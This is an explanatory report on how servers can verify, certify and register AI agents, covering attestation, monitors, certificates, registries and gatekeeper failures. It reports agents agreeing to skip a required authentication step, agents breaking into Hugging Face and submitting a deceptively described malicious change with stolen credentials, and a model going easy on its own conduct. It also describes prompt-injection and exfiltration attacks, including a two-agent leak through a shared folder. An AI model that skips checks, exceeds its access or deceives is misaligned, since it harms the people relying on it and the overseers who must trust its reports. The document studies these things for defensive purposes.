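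A host can still mislead others with a valid record. It could run the same question through the agent ten times and publish only a favorable answer. VET also doesn't check freshness, so the host can present an old decision as a new one. Both problems matter to a server about to act on the decision. The server could solve the second by including a nonce in the request, but it can't detect answers that the host discarded.

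AEGIS watches what an agent does while it runs. Li and colleagues designed it for shared computing clusters, where an agent usually inherits all the permissions of the researcher who started it. An instruction hidden in a data file could therefore lead the agent to copy another project's data with valid credentials. AEGIS gives each job a signed profile of permitted files, network addresses, tools and amounts of data. A monitor in the operating system records the agent's actions and sends signed evidence to a verifier once a second by default. If the agent violates the profile, the system can slow it down, cut off its access to files, suspend the job or end it.

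In tests on a real machine, AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack in each of three trials, typically after about 500 milliseconds. That delay mostly reflects the one-second interval, because the attacks began about halfway through it. Typically, between 50 and 519 bytes escaped before detection, which is very little research data but more than enough for a password. AEGIS raised no false alarms over 42 legitimate actions, though this is a small sample. In one of the attacks, one agent left data in a shared folder for another to send out. AEGIS detected this by comparing the two agents' activity, while a monitor that examined each agent separately missed it.

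The profile defines what counts as a violation, so anything it wrongly permits passes. Users can write the profile themselves, choose a template or have a language model derive one from the task description. The last option again breaks Mellafe Zuvic's rule against policies that come from a model's output. Li and colleagues advise human review where the stakes are high. AEGIS also depends on a trustworthy operating system and on control of the machines. A cluster's owner has that control, but Northmill can't install a monitor at Portline. Northmill would have to accept Portline's reports or run agent B on its own machines.

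### What the server still has to trust

With attestation, a server no longer has to take the operator's word, but it must trust several other parties. The chip's manufacturer vouches for the keys that sign the evidence, so anyone who obtained those keys could forge evidence for any program. In 2025 researchers with physical access to servers defeated the protections on recent Intel and AMD chips, and both companies replied that such attacks are outside their products' threat model, according to SecurityWeek. Schneier (2025) objects in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the hardware is supposed to protect against attackers with physical access.

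Schneier's objection is especially strong for agents, because the operator whose honesty is in question may own the server. As a partial answer, Birkholz and colleagues describe accepting evidence only from particular machines in places known to be secure. In practice that often means a cloud provider's data centre. Proof-of-Guardrail, for example, relies on Amazon to measure the program correctly and protect the signing keys. Amazon has a strong commercial reason not to cheat, but it is also the operator's supplier.

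The evidence also has to belong to the machine at the other end of the connection. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying attestation to an encrypted connection. None prevented a client from checking a genuine machine and then sending its data to a different one, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The problem affected products from Meta and Edgeless Systems, and an IETF group is working on a standard with formally checked security.

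Most agents call a model that runs on another company's servers, where the operator's hardware can't measure it. In the Proof-of-Guardrail tests, GPT-5.1 and Llama Guard ran on outside services, and the enclave attested only to the code that called them. VET has the same gap, because a Web Proof shows that a provider returned certain text, but VET assumes that the provider used the model it named.

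An operator that runs an open model on its own hardware can close this gap. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe the Trusted Agent Platform, a research design that extends the protected area to the graphics chips that run the model and logs every action. For a closed model, only the developer could provide the attestation, so a server that requires proof of which model is behind a request depends on the developer's cooperation. Mathematical proofs that need no trusted hardware were still far too slow for large models when Grigor and colleagues compared the options.

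The measured program can also be at fault. Otsuka and colleagues note that trusted hardware will faithfully run whatever code it receives, including buggy or malicious code. For a simple program that always behaves the same way, knowing the code is nearly as good as knowing the behaviour, but an approved agent may still follow malicious instructions in an email. Combinations of approved tools can be dangerous too. A tool that reads customer records and a tool that sends email may each be harmless alone, but together they can leak the records.

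Finally, the server has to make the check itself and not leave it to a model. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe an experiment in which two agents were supposed to authenticate each other before they cooperated. In one run, the agents agreed to skip half the procedure, even though their instructions required all of it.

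## The case for certificates and registries run by third parties

Attestation can show Northmill which program agent B is running, but not whether the program is any good. Northmill could find out by attacking the agent in a test environment for several weeks, but as a furniture maker it has neither the staff nor the time, and Portline can't open its systems to every customer who wants to test the agent. Supporters of third-party certification want one specialist to test it and publish a result that every customer can use.

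*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to road safety. Training makes drivers safer, but roads also need traffic lights, and number plates link each car to a person. Most AI safety research tries to make the agent itself safer, as training does for drivers. Certificates are part of the surrounding infrastructure, like lights and plates, and let others decide how to deal with an agent they can't change. A server could refuse an agent that lacks certain safeguards, much as a browser warns about a website without encryption.

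### What an assessor can know

Chan and colleagues suggest that a certificate could list an agent's tools, its capabilities, how much it may do without human approval, and how it handles sensitive information. Some of these claims are much easier to check than others. An assessor can read the list of tools in the agent's configuration and inspect the code that deletes confidential data. Measuring what an agent can do after its operator has modified it would probably require records of its behaviour, which may contain customers' data, and nobody yet has a good way to do this without exposing that data.

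A promise that an agent will never break a safety rule is even harder to verify. Suppose agent B passes 5,000 independent tests without a failure. Its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.06% (three divided by 5,000, at 95% confidence), or six failures in 10,000 similar tasks. That estimate assumes that the tests resemble real use, but an attacker will look for a case the assessor didn't try.

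Chan and colleagues want certificates to claim only what assessors can feasibly know, because a stronger claim would give people a false sense of security. They also warn that the certifier may be incompetent, beholden to its customers or failing to do the checks. TRUSTe, now called TrustArc, sold privacy seals to websites and said it verified their privacy policies, but often did no checking. Sites with bad practices have the most to gain from a seal that is easy to get, and one study found that sites with the TRUSTe seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it.

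Some servers can do without a certificate because they can check the agent's work. A company that receives code from an agent can run tests on it before using it. Northmill can't do the same with a delivery address, since the harm happens when the database releases it.

### The life of a certificate

If Portline applies for a certificate for agent B, it first has to define what the certifier will assess: the model and its version, the standing instructions, and the tools and data the agent can reach. AIUC-1, a standard from a startup called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), leaves much of this to the applicant. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser notes that the standard doesn't define "AI agent". Portline could certify the agent that answers customers' questions and leave out the one that books freight, so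 Northmill has to check what the certificate covers as well as whether Portline has one.

The assessment comes next and usually takes four to eight weeks under AIUC-1, according to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), a guide from the first firm authorised to audit against the standard. AIUC looks for gaps in the applicant's policies and safeguards and helps fix them. It then tests the agent with simulated attacks, including prompt injections and attempts to cause unsafe tool calls. Finally, an auditor such as Schellman reviews the evidence.

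If agent B passes, the certifier issues a certificate. A server needs a version that software can read and check, which might look like this:

```
{
  "issuer": "freight-certifier",
  "subject": "portline-agent-b",
  "build": "sha256:9f2c...",
  "tools": ["read-order", "book-freight"],
  "tested": "2026-09-01",
  "expires": "2027-09-01",
  "status": "list 12, entry 408"
}
```

The certifier signs the whole record. "build" is a hash of the model, instructions and tools it tested, and "status" shows where to find out whether it has since withdrawn the certificate. When agent B asks for the address for order 4417, Northmill's server would take these steps:

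1. Confirm that Northmill accepts this certifier and that the signature is valid.
2. Check the expiry date.
3. Look up entry 408 in the certifier's current status list.
4. Send a nonce, get fresh attestation evidence from agent B, and compare the measured build with the one in the certificate.
5. Confirm that the certificate covers the kind of task agent B wants to do.

The request must then pass Northmill's ordinary permission rules. Step 4 is needed because a certificate isn't secret, so anyone could copy agent B's and present it as their own. Chan and colleagues leave open how to match a certificate to a particular running copy of an agent, and attestation is one possible answer.

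Step 3 involves the same trade-off as checking for a cancelled token. An hourly copy of the status list may be out of date, while checking with the certifier on every request makes Northmill's orders depend on the certifier's server and lets the certifier see who Northmill is dealing with. Certificates that last only a few minutes make the list unnecessary, but the certifier has to be online to renew them.

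### When the agent changes

A certificate can become stale long before it expires. Four changes at Portline could each make the September tests a poor guide to what agent B does in December:

| Change | Why the old result may not hold | Does the build hash reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | It may fall for attacks that the old one resisted | Yes if Portline runs the model; a hosted model can change under the same name |
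| New standing instructions | Portline may have dropped a line telling the agent to confirm new addresses | Yes, if the hash covers the instructions |
| A new email tool | The agent can now send out what it could previously only read | Yes, if the hash covers the tools |
| Months of stored memories | Earlier conversations may influence later actions | No, unless the hash covers the memory |

A new model can have a very large effect, as Mellafe Zuvic's test of 27 models showed. A new tool brings its own risks and also creates new combinations. Ten tools make 45 possible pairs, and an eleventh adds ten untested pairs.

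The build hash reveals the first three changes but not whether they matter, since correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions changes the hash just as a new model does. If every change required a new four-to-eight-week assessment, a company that updates its agent monthly would hardly ever have a valid certificate. The certifier has to treat minor and major changes differently, perhaps by rerunning automated tests after a small edit and suspending the certificate when the agent gains a tool that can send data outside.

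AIUC-1 checks follow a mainly fixed schedule, in which AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter and the auditor returns once a year. A change made the day after a test could therefore go untested for almost three months. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

Revocation is the last stage, and its rules are the least developed. A failed retest or an undisclosed change of model is a fairly clear reason to withdraw a certificate. It is less clear what a certifier should do when an attack succeeds against one customer's copy of an agent, since other copies may have different instructions and tools. Chan and colleagues also ask what recourse people should have if they relied on a certificate that turns out to be wrong.

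### Four kinds of issuer

Governments, federations of registries, private certifiers and card networks could all vouch for agents, but they would vouch for different things. One design of each kind shows the range:

| Scheme | Who issues | Who checks | Who bears the loss | Use in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-corp registry | A state or national registry | Whoever deals with the agent | The A-corp, and in some cases its human owners | None; it is a legal proposal |
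| NANDA | Any issuer that a group of users recognises | Whoever looks up the agent | Left to the bodies that run each registry | Prototypes and company trials |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC, with an outside auditor | Business customers, mostly before they buy | Insurers, for losses the policy covers | A growing group of AI companies, but only a few accredited auditors |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa | The shop or its network provider | Usually the shop or the cardholder's bank, under ordinary card rules | Open to merchants and developers |

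#### A public registry

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company called an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. AI agents would run it, identifiable humans would own it, and it could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. A public registry would list each A-corp's owners and the public keys its agents use to sign.

The registry could also record what each key may do. Portline's A-corp might register agent B's key for freight contracts of up to €10,000 until the end of the year. If agent B then signed a €12,000 contract, Northmill's software would check the amount against the registered limit and reject the signature. This would be simpler than dealing with a human employee, because a court may later have to work out what the company's board had privately authorised that employee to do.

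The protection comes from making somebody responsible, as nobody at the registry would test agent B. If a sub-agent misuses a key, the A-corp is liable and can't plead that only one of its agents misbehaved, so whoever manages the A-corp has a reason to hand out keys carefully. The human owners could also be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm. But a right to sue an A-corp with €500 in its account is worth very little. Arbel and colleagues expect businesses to refuse large deals with A-corps that couldn't cover the damage, so those businesses need to see the A-corp's finances as well as its keys.

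They doubt that enough businesses would adopt the system voluntarily. Voluntary checks also wouldn't protect someone like a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car, who never had a chance to check its registration. Some agents will present false credentials, some buyers and sellers both want secrecy, and others would rather not know who they are dealing with. They therefore want the law to require agents to register and businesses to check, and to make businesses that don't check jointly liable. The registry doesn't exist yet, but the signatures would work much like those that already secure websites, and Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations governed partly by software.

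#### A federated index

NANDA, a project led from MIT with contributors from companies including Cisco and Akamai, spreads the work across many issuers. *Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) describes a central index that holds a record of at most 120 bytes for each agent. The record points to a longer signed document, called AgentFacts, that lists the agent's current addresses, capabilities and certificates. An agent can update this document without changing the index.

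Companies, industry groups and certification authorities could each run a "trust zone" with its own rules for issuing and revoking certificates, and zones could agree to recognise one another. A server can limit which issuers it accepts and require, for example, two independent audits. The design aims to make revocations take effect in under a second, using status lists and credentials that last less than five minutes. A server can keep the index record in memory much longer (an hour in the paper's example), so it has to check the certificate's status separately.

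No single body controls admission, but every server has to decide which issuers to trust, which is close to the problem that outside certification was meant to solve for it. If Portline's certificate comes from an authority Northmill doesn't know, and an authority it does know recognises that issuer only through a third, Northmill has to judge how much to trust the chain. The format even lets operators certify their own agents.

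A listing in a registry may also mean less than it appears to. Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions*, compare NANDA with four other systems, including the official registry of MCP tools. To publish a tool there, a developer logs in with an account at GitHub, the code-hosting site, and proves control of a web domain if the tool's name includes one. The registry stores a description of the tool and leaves the security of its code to the sites that host it. A listing therefore shows who published a tool, not that anybody tested it. (Singh and colleagues include several of NANDA's designers, so their comparison isn't a neutral one.)

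#### Private certification with insurance

AIUC-1 comes closest to the assessment that a server like Northmill's lacks, because AIUC tests what the agent does. The standard has more than 50 requirements in areas such as security, reliability and privacy. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, went through more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures, according to AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026). Based on the results, insurers offered to cover losses such as those caused by an agent giving a customer wrong information.

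Other certificate holders include the coding tool Cursor, the legal AI company Harvey and the accounting firm KPMG. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit, began letting companies display the certification in its public registry of cloud and AI providers. In October AICPA, the American accountants' body, announced a joint certification with AIUC (Bramwell, 2026). Auditors are still scarce, though. When the accounting firm Sensiba (2026) gained full accreditation in November, it described itself as one of only a few.

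A certificate can cover less than its holder's name suggests. KPMG's covers a single agent, which interviews the firm's staff to collect their expertise. KPMG's Aisha Tahirkheli told CFO Dive that the certification is "evidence of rigor" but doesn't eliminate risk. Companies also receive the result in a form meant for people. *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, another holder, lists a certificate, an audit report and a badge for websites and sales material. These help a purchasing department choose a supplier, but Northmill's database would need something like the signed record above to check agent B during a request.

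The main objection concerns AIUC's many roles. It writes the standard, helps applicants meet it, tests their agents, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells the insurance. The applicant also chooses its own auditor, who may want to be hired again. Zeltser compares this to the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. In the terms used earlier, AIUC is organisationally but not financially independent of the operators it certifies.

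#### Card networks

A shop has a narrower problem than Northmill. It mainly needs to distinguish a customer's shopping agent from a bot testing stolen cards. Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 to help shops do this. Visa approves the company behind an agent and adds the agent's public key to a registry. The agent then signs its requests to shops.

Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains that the shop's software uses the details of the request to rebuild the text that the agent signed, then verifies the signature with the agent's public key. The signed information includes whether the agent is browsing or buying, and can help the shop recognise the customer. According to VentureBeat, the company that delivers a shop's web pages can do the checking, so the shop may not have to change its checkout.

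Visa also controls which agent operators stay in its programme. According to a guide from Eco, a vendor, operators must register and prove their identity, and revoking a compromised operator's keys across the network takes minutes. That is the fastest removal among the schemes already operating, partly because Visa runs the whole list. In Mastercard's rival programme, Agent Pay, registered agents pay with special tokens instead of card numbers.

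Visa could spread its system quickly because shops already deal with it. Visa's *From bot to buyer* counts more than 175 million places that accept its cards and argues that shops can't build a separate connection for every AI company. That figure is the protocol's potential reach, not the number of shops that check agents' signatures today. And a valid signature, like a valid token, doesn't show that the customer wanted the purchase.

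### Does liability make an issuer strict?

An issuer that charges applicants has a reason to be lenient, and the usual remedy is to make it pay for its mistakes. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that safety auditors have a conflict of interest when the developers of the most advanced models choose them, whereas compulsory liability insurance would make insurers risk their own money on their assessments. AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist similarly told Fortune (2025) that insurers track where things go wrong and can often insist on precautions.

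How well this works depends on how much of the loss the issuer bears. Let F be what the issuer earns from approving an agent, p the chance of a serious failure, L the loss it would cause and s the issuer's share of that loss. Approving the agent is profitable if:

F > s × p × L

Suppose the issuer would earn €20,000 by approving an agent with a 2% chance of causing a €2 million loss. The expected loss is €40,000. An issuer that bears all of it should refuse, demand a safer agent or charge more, but one that bears only a tenth expects to pay €4,000 and so makes money by approving the agent.

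AIUC's founders say that losses on certified agents would hit the company directly. But traditional insurers hold the risk on their balance sheets, according to TBPN Digest's (2026) summary of an interview with Kvist. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports that AIUC earns commission on a partner insurer's policies, some of it contingent. Contingent commission typically falls when claims are high, so AIUC loses something when a certified agent fails, but probably far less than the insurer. The insurer has the stronger reason to want strict tests, and it can refuse to cover agents if AIUC's tests are poor.

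Insurance also gives nobody a reason to prevent harm that the policy doesn't cover. ElevenLabs' policy covers financial losses from false statements, data leaks and unauthorised advice. The false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police wasted investigators' time, but it is hard to see who would have claimed for it, or how much.

The card networks are a good test of the liability argument because they have divided losses among thousands of banks and millions of shops for decades. When someone uses a stolen card online, the shop usually has to return the money. If the shop used the networks' extra identity check, in which the bank asks the cardholder to confirm the purchase, the loss usually moves to the bank. This gives shops a good reason to use the check even though they lose some impatient customers. Liability changes how shops and banks behave, but Visa, which writes the rules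 and earns fees on the payments, doesn't normally pay for the fraud.

When Visa approves a bad shopping agent, its direct share s in the formula is close to zero. It still has reasons to be careful, because banks and shops that keep losing money to approved agents will complain, block those agents or favour a competitor. But these pressures come from Visa's customers and its reputation, and they would work more slowly than a bill for each mistake.

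Agents also raise disputes that the old rules don't fit well. AP2, Google's protocol for agent payments, starts from the problem that today's liability rules assume a person is using a trusted website or app directly. Suppose a customer asks an approved agent to buy a grey sofa for under €900, and hidden text on a product page leads it to order a €2,400 one. The card wasn't stolen, the customer did choose the agent, and the shop delivered what the agent ordered. The bank, the shop and the agent's operator could each argue that another of them should pay.

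The Trusted Agent Protocol doesn't settle that argument. ATXP's *Visa Trusted Agent Protocol Explained* describes the protocol as the technical part of a wider programme, Visa Intelligent Commerce, which also includes Visa's commitments on disputes and liability. A shop can therefore verify the agent's signature and still have to read the dispute rules to find out whether it will keep the €2,400.

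## The case against a central gatekeeper

Visa can cut off a compromised operator's shopping agents within minutes, and it could do the same to an honest competitor's. Opponents of central gatekeepers mostly accept that agents need limits, but they object to letting any single body, whether a registry, a certifier or a company as large as Amazon, shut an agent out of much of the economy.

Some of this opposition comes from people who build cryptocurrencies and similar systems. As *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes their values, people should be able to build things without asking permission, and systems should survive without depending on a trusted middleman. The survey traces these values to the cypherpunks, whose tradition also produced end-to-end encrypted messaging and BitTorrent. (It adds that many cryptocurrency projects are "decentralized in name only".)

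Kroehl (2026), whose company MolTrust runs a registry of agents, makes a narrower complaint in *Trust Without Trusting*. Kroehl accepts that a marketplace may set its own rules, but points out that whoever sets the rules can secretly apply them selectively. A marketplace could delay a rival's application and call it a security review, and the rival could not prove otherwise.

Checking every request with an outside certifier reduces privacy somewhat and depends on the certifier staying online. Both problems grow when everyone uses the same certifier. Kroehl doubts that any single certifier can stay trustworthy for years, because people leave, companies change hands, and a government or an attacker can seize a server.

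### DigiNotar

The web has tried outside certification on a large scale. When a browser opens a bank's website, it must verify that the server belongs to the bank. A certificate authority checks who controls the domain name, then signs a certificate that links the name to the server's key. Browsers come with a list of trusted authorities, and in 2011 almost any authority on the list could issue a certificate for any website.

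DigiNotar was a Dutch authority on that list. In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into its systems and issued at least 531 false certificates, including one for Google's sites. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, found that one login with a weak password gave access to all the servers that issued certificates. DigiNotar had passed outside audits. It discovered the break-in on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it could find, but it missed the Google one and didn't warn the public.

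In August somebody used that certificate to spy on people in Iran. The attacker diverted traffic meant for Google to another server, which presented the false certificate, and most browsers showed the connection as secure. Fox-IT counted about 300,000 affected internet addresses, nearly all of them Iranian. The attack was discovered because Google's browser, Chrome, had a built-in list of the authorities allowed to issue certificates for Google. Chrome showed a warning to a user in Iran, who posted about it on a Google forum.

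An authority that many people rely on is hard to remove even after its failure is known. Browser makers soon stopped trusting DigiNotar, and the company was bankrupt by 20 September. Its genuine certificates stopped working too, including those on Dutch government websites. Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands at the government's request to give officials time to replace them.

The web had dozens of gatekeepers at the time, but this didn't solve the problem because any of them could endanger every site. Each extra authority added risk. If a browser trusts 100 authorities and each has a 0.1% chance of a break-in during a year, the chance of at least one break-in is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%.

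### Certificate Transparency

Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, which Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper set out in RFC 6962 in 2013. Authorities submit their certificates to public logs. A log returns a signed promise to publish the certificate within a set time, usually 24 hours. The website presents these promises along with its certificate, and the browser rejects a certificate without them. Domain owners can then watch the logs for certificates they never requested.

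The log also has to be unable to rewrite its own history. It arranges certificates in a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one is left. With four certificates, a to d, the final hash is:

root = H(H(H(a), H(b)), H(H(c), H(d)))

The log's operator signs the root. To prove that c is in the tree, the operator only needs to supply H(d) and the combined hash of a and b, from which anyone can recompute the root. A log of a billion certificates needs about 30 hashes for such a proof. If the operator deletes or alters an old entry, the new root is inconsistent with the earlier ones. A dishonest operator could still show different trees to different people, so observers need to compare the roots they receive.

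In September 2015 the logs showed that a subsidiary of Symantec, a large authority, had issued certificates for google.com that Google hadn't asked for. Symantec blamed internal testing and reported 23 such certificates. Google quickly found more in the logs, and Symantec then counted another 164 covering 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. In 2018 Chrome began requiring all new certificates to be logged and stopped trusting Symantec's older certificates.

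The web still has powerful gatekeepers, now mostly browser makers. Google, which punished Symantec through its browser, also owned the affected domain and ran some of the logs. Certificate Transparency gave outsiders the evidence to judge whether the punishment was fair, but they had no say in the decision.

### What carries over to agents

A certifier of agents could publish every certificate and withdrawal in the same kind of log. If an intruder at the certifier issued a false certificate in agent B's name, Portline could spot it. Northmill could also limit the damage by accepting each certifier only for certain tasks, which browsers in 2011 mostly didn't do. A break-in at a firm that certifies freight agents would then have no effect on payments.

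A central gatekeeper would be at risk of a break-in. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI agents, reported that attackers stole one of its keys in March and used it to run up charges on public AI models. In May attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information. A gatekeeper would be a more tempting target than METR because it would have the power to admit or refuse agents, which METR lacks.

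Other parts of the web's solution don't transfer well. Google knew at once that it hadn't requested a certificate for google.com. But an agent's certificate may contain a judgement, such as that the agent resists prompt injection, and nobody can tell from a log entry whether the certifier tested this properly. Publishing individual permissions would also reveal who works with whom. And a delay of 24 hours is far too long for an agent that can empty an account in seconds.

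For opponents of gatekeepers, the biggest gap is that the logs record only the certificates authorities issue, not their refusals. If a certifier unfairly turned away a competitor's agent, the logs would have no entry for it.

### Who pays the investigator?

An outside body also needs money and access, and it may get both from the company it is judging. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) discloses that the investigators used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models.

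They needed the credits because they had about 1,300 transcripts to examine, many of them millions of tokens long. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, but it was also one of the two models in the attack and accounted for about 5% of the agents. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) objects that the company being examined also supplied the tool and the funding.

METR raises the same concern about the model. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-looking description. The model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked a second copy of the model to review the case, the second copy suggested that the first had, if anything, been too harsh. METR found no instance of the model lying in its analysis, but can't rule it out.

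METR says it takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though it does accept "significant free tokens" from developers. It is funded by donations and a small contract with the EU's AI Office, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues instead that evaluators should be fairly paid for their work, as they are in established industries.

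OpenAI's control over access probably gave it more influence than the credits did.­

Donors or a government could replace $400,000, but only OpenAI could supply the transcripts. OpenAI also decided which dates and questions were in scope, and it could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. METR also admits it worried that a critical report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and says this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction. It stands by its findings, several of which are embarrassing for OpenAI, and credits the company with sharing more data each time METR asked.

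Others think an inquiry shouldn't require the consent of the company being investigated. In September the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) published a letter asking OpenAI whether it had restricted what the investigators could see. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams noted that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony. Such a body wouldn't need a company's consent, but it would be a more powerful central authority, which opponents of gatekeepers want to avoid.

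### Sites that refuse outside agents

Resource owners can be gatekeepers too. Banks that block third-party agents have a good financial reason, because if an agent using a customer's password loses money, the customer will probably ask the bank to refund it. But the block also keeps out competitors' agents.

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity has tested a similar refusal in court. Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an AI agent that can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon says that Perplexity agreed in 2024 to pause agentic shopping, then resumed it and disguised the agent as a Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*. Amazon sued in November 2025, accusing Perplexity of secretly entering private customer accounts, creating security risks and ignoring repeated requests to stop.

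Perplexity answers that users have a right to choose their own AI. It says Amazon wants to keep Comet out because agents "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*. Both accounts of Amazon's motives could be true. A shop can have good reason to worry about software that hides its identity inside customers' accounts and also lose advertising income when that software does the shopping.

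A federal judge sided with Amazon in March 2026 and temporarily barred Perplexity's Comet agent from its site, finding strong evidence that the agent broke a federal law against computer hacking. The Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the ban on 4 August. The law applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, and the court held that the user directing Comet, not Perplexity, was probably the one accessing Amazon's servers. The court added that a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

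Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called the tool "uniquely reckless", as Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports. On 10 September the court left the decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

In *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, Rijo (2026) goes further than the court did by concluding that retailers and publishers now face agents that no statute lets them bar. The ruling is preliminary, the lawsuit continues in San Francisco, and the judges didn't order Amazon to serve Comet. Amazon can still try to block Comet by technical means if it can recognise it. Standards that make agents sign their requests would help sites refuse agents as well as admit them, which is one reason supporters of an open web are wary of such standards.

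### Checking the gatekeeper's decisions

Several designs are meant to reduce how much anyone has to trust a gatekeeper. In Kroehl's design, an agent carries a signed statement of its permissions, much like the Open Agent Passport. The registry compares each proposed action with this statement and signs a verdict. Anyone with the same inputs can rerun the comparison, so the registry can't misapply the rules without leaving evidence.

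Kroehl also wants a group of rival companies to be able to verify that no member has quietly taken over their shared scheme. The planned test requires five conditions to hold at once:

- At least 31 days have passed since the group fixed its thresholds, with no valid objection.
- At least 101 qualified organisations take part.
- They fall into at least four independent clusters.
- No organisation has more than 10% of the voting weight.
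- No cluster has more than 33%.

The software works out the clusters from who endorses whom. Suppose one company creates 60 fake members in a group of 120, where every member has equal weight, and the fake members get past the filter for fake accounts. If nearly the same parties endorse all 60, the software treats them as one cluster with 50% of the weight, so the test fails.

This means people don't have to trust whoever announces that the conditions hold, because others can recompute the answer from published data. They still have to trust whoever writes the rules and supplies the data. If the registry publishes a false trust score, everyone will recompute the same wrong result. The five conditions also measure how widely organisations have adopted the scheme, not whether a marketplace was right to refuse a particular agent. For now, MolTrust alone runs the registry, which had only dozens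 of agents in June 2026. The network-wide test isn't in use, and in its first phase only approved verifiers under contract would be able to rerun it.

### Proof without disclosure

A gatekeeper may need private information to make a decision. Suppose Northmill gives delivery addresses only to carriers insured for at least €10,000, and Portline doesn't want to reveal how much cover it has. A zero-knowledge proof would let Portline's agent show that the company meets the rule without disclosing the amount.

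Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, define what such a proof has to establish. The agent knows a secret key sk, a random number ρ, its private attributes a, the request q and the context c. The server sees only an identifier, id, two hashes, h₁ and h₂, and the policy's reference number, plus a nonce and a time. The proof shows that:

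- Commit(sk, ρ) = id, so the proof belongs to this agent.
- Hash(q) = h₁, so it covers this request.
- Hash(c) = h₂, so it applies in this context.
- Policy(a, q, c) = 1, so the request satisfies the policy.

An attacker can't reuse the proof for another agent or a different request, and the server rejects a nonce it has already accepted. In the prototype, making a proof took about 0.35 seconds and checking one took 0.31, including the time to start the software. The policy it used was very small, and larger ones would take longer to prove. The prototype leaves out the context check.

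Northmill no longer needs to see Portline's private data, but it still needs someone to vouch for that data. The four conditions don't require an insurer to sign the figure, so agent B could enter €250,000 and produce a valid proof. Requiring the insurer's signature would fix this by bringing back a trusted issuer. Northmill must also trust whoever wrote the policy and whoever ran the one-time setup that created the proving keys, since anyone who kept the secret values from that setup could forge proofs. The proof covers the request the server approved, which may differ from the action software later carries out.

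### Several evaluators

Splitting the decision among several evaluators also weakens a central gatekeeper. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system for reviewing risky changes to cloud services. When an agent proposes to shut down a server, for example, the system compiles a file with the proposed action, the state of the server, the relevant policies, the risk and the limits on what the agent may do. Seven evaluators examine the same file. Two check policy, two check what else depends on the server, one assesses risk, one simulates the result and one can pass the case to a human.

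A high-risk change needs four approvals from at least three of the five types of evaluator, and some evaluators can veto changes to protected systems. If the change passes, a broker issues a credential for that action on that server, typically valid for five minutes.

He and Yu tested the system on 10,000 synthetic requests, 2,400 of them unsafe. It blocked or escalated every unsafe request, while a single policy check let 336 through. With one evaluator making the decision, 61 of 200 cases with malformed evaluator output would have passed. The whole process took a median of 53 milliseconds. He and Yu chose the types of failure themselves, so the perfect blocking rate mainly shows that the software follows its own rules.

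The protection depends on the evaluators making different mistakes. If each of seven evaluators independently approves 5% of unsafe requests, at least four will approve the same unsafe request only about 0.02% of the time. But if all seven rely on the same out-of-date record, they may all be wrong at once. In the prototype, the evaluators read one file, compiled by one component, and ran in one deployment on Amazon's cloud. The design removes the single evaluator that makes the final decision, but it keeps the compiler of the file, the broker and whoever sets the voting rules.

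### Public registries on a blockchain

ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, replaces the company that runs the list of agents with three public registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing its services. The reputation registry collects feedback from customers, and the validation registry records the results of outside checks, such as rerunning the agent's work or examining an attestation. Kroehl's company had indexed 44,355 agents from this ecosystem by June 2026.

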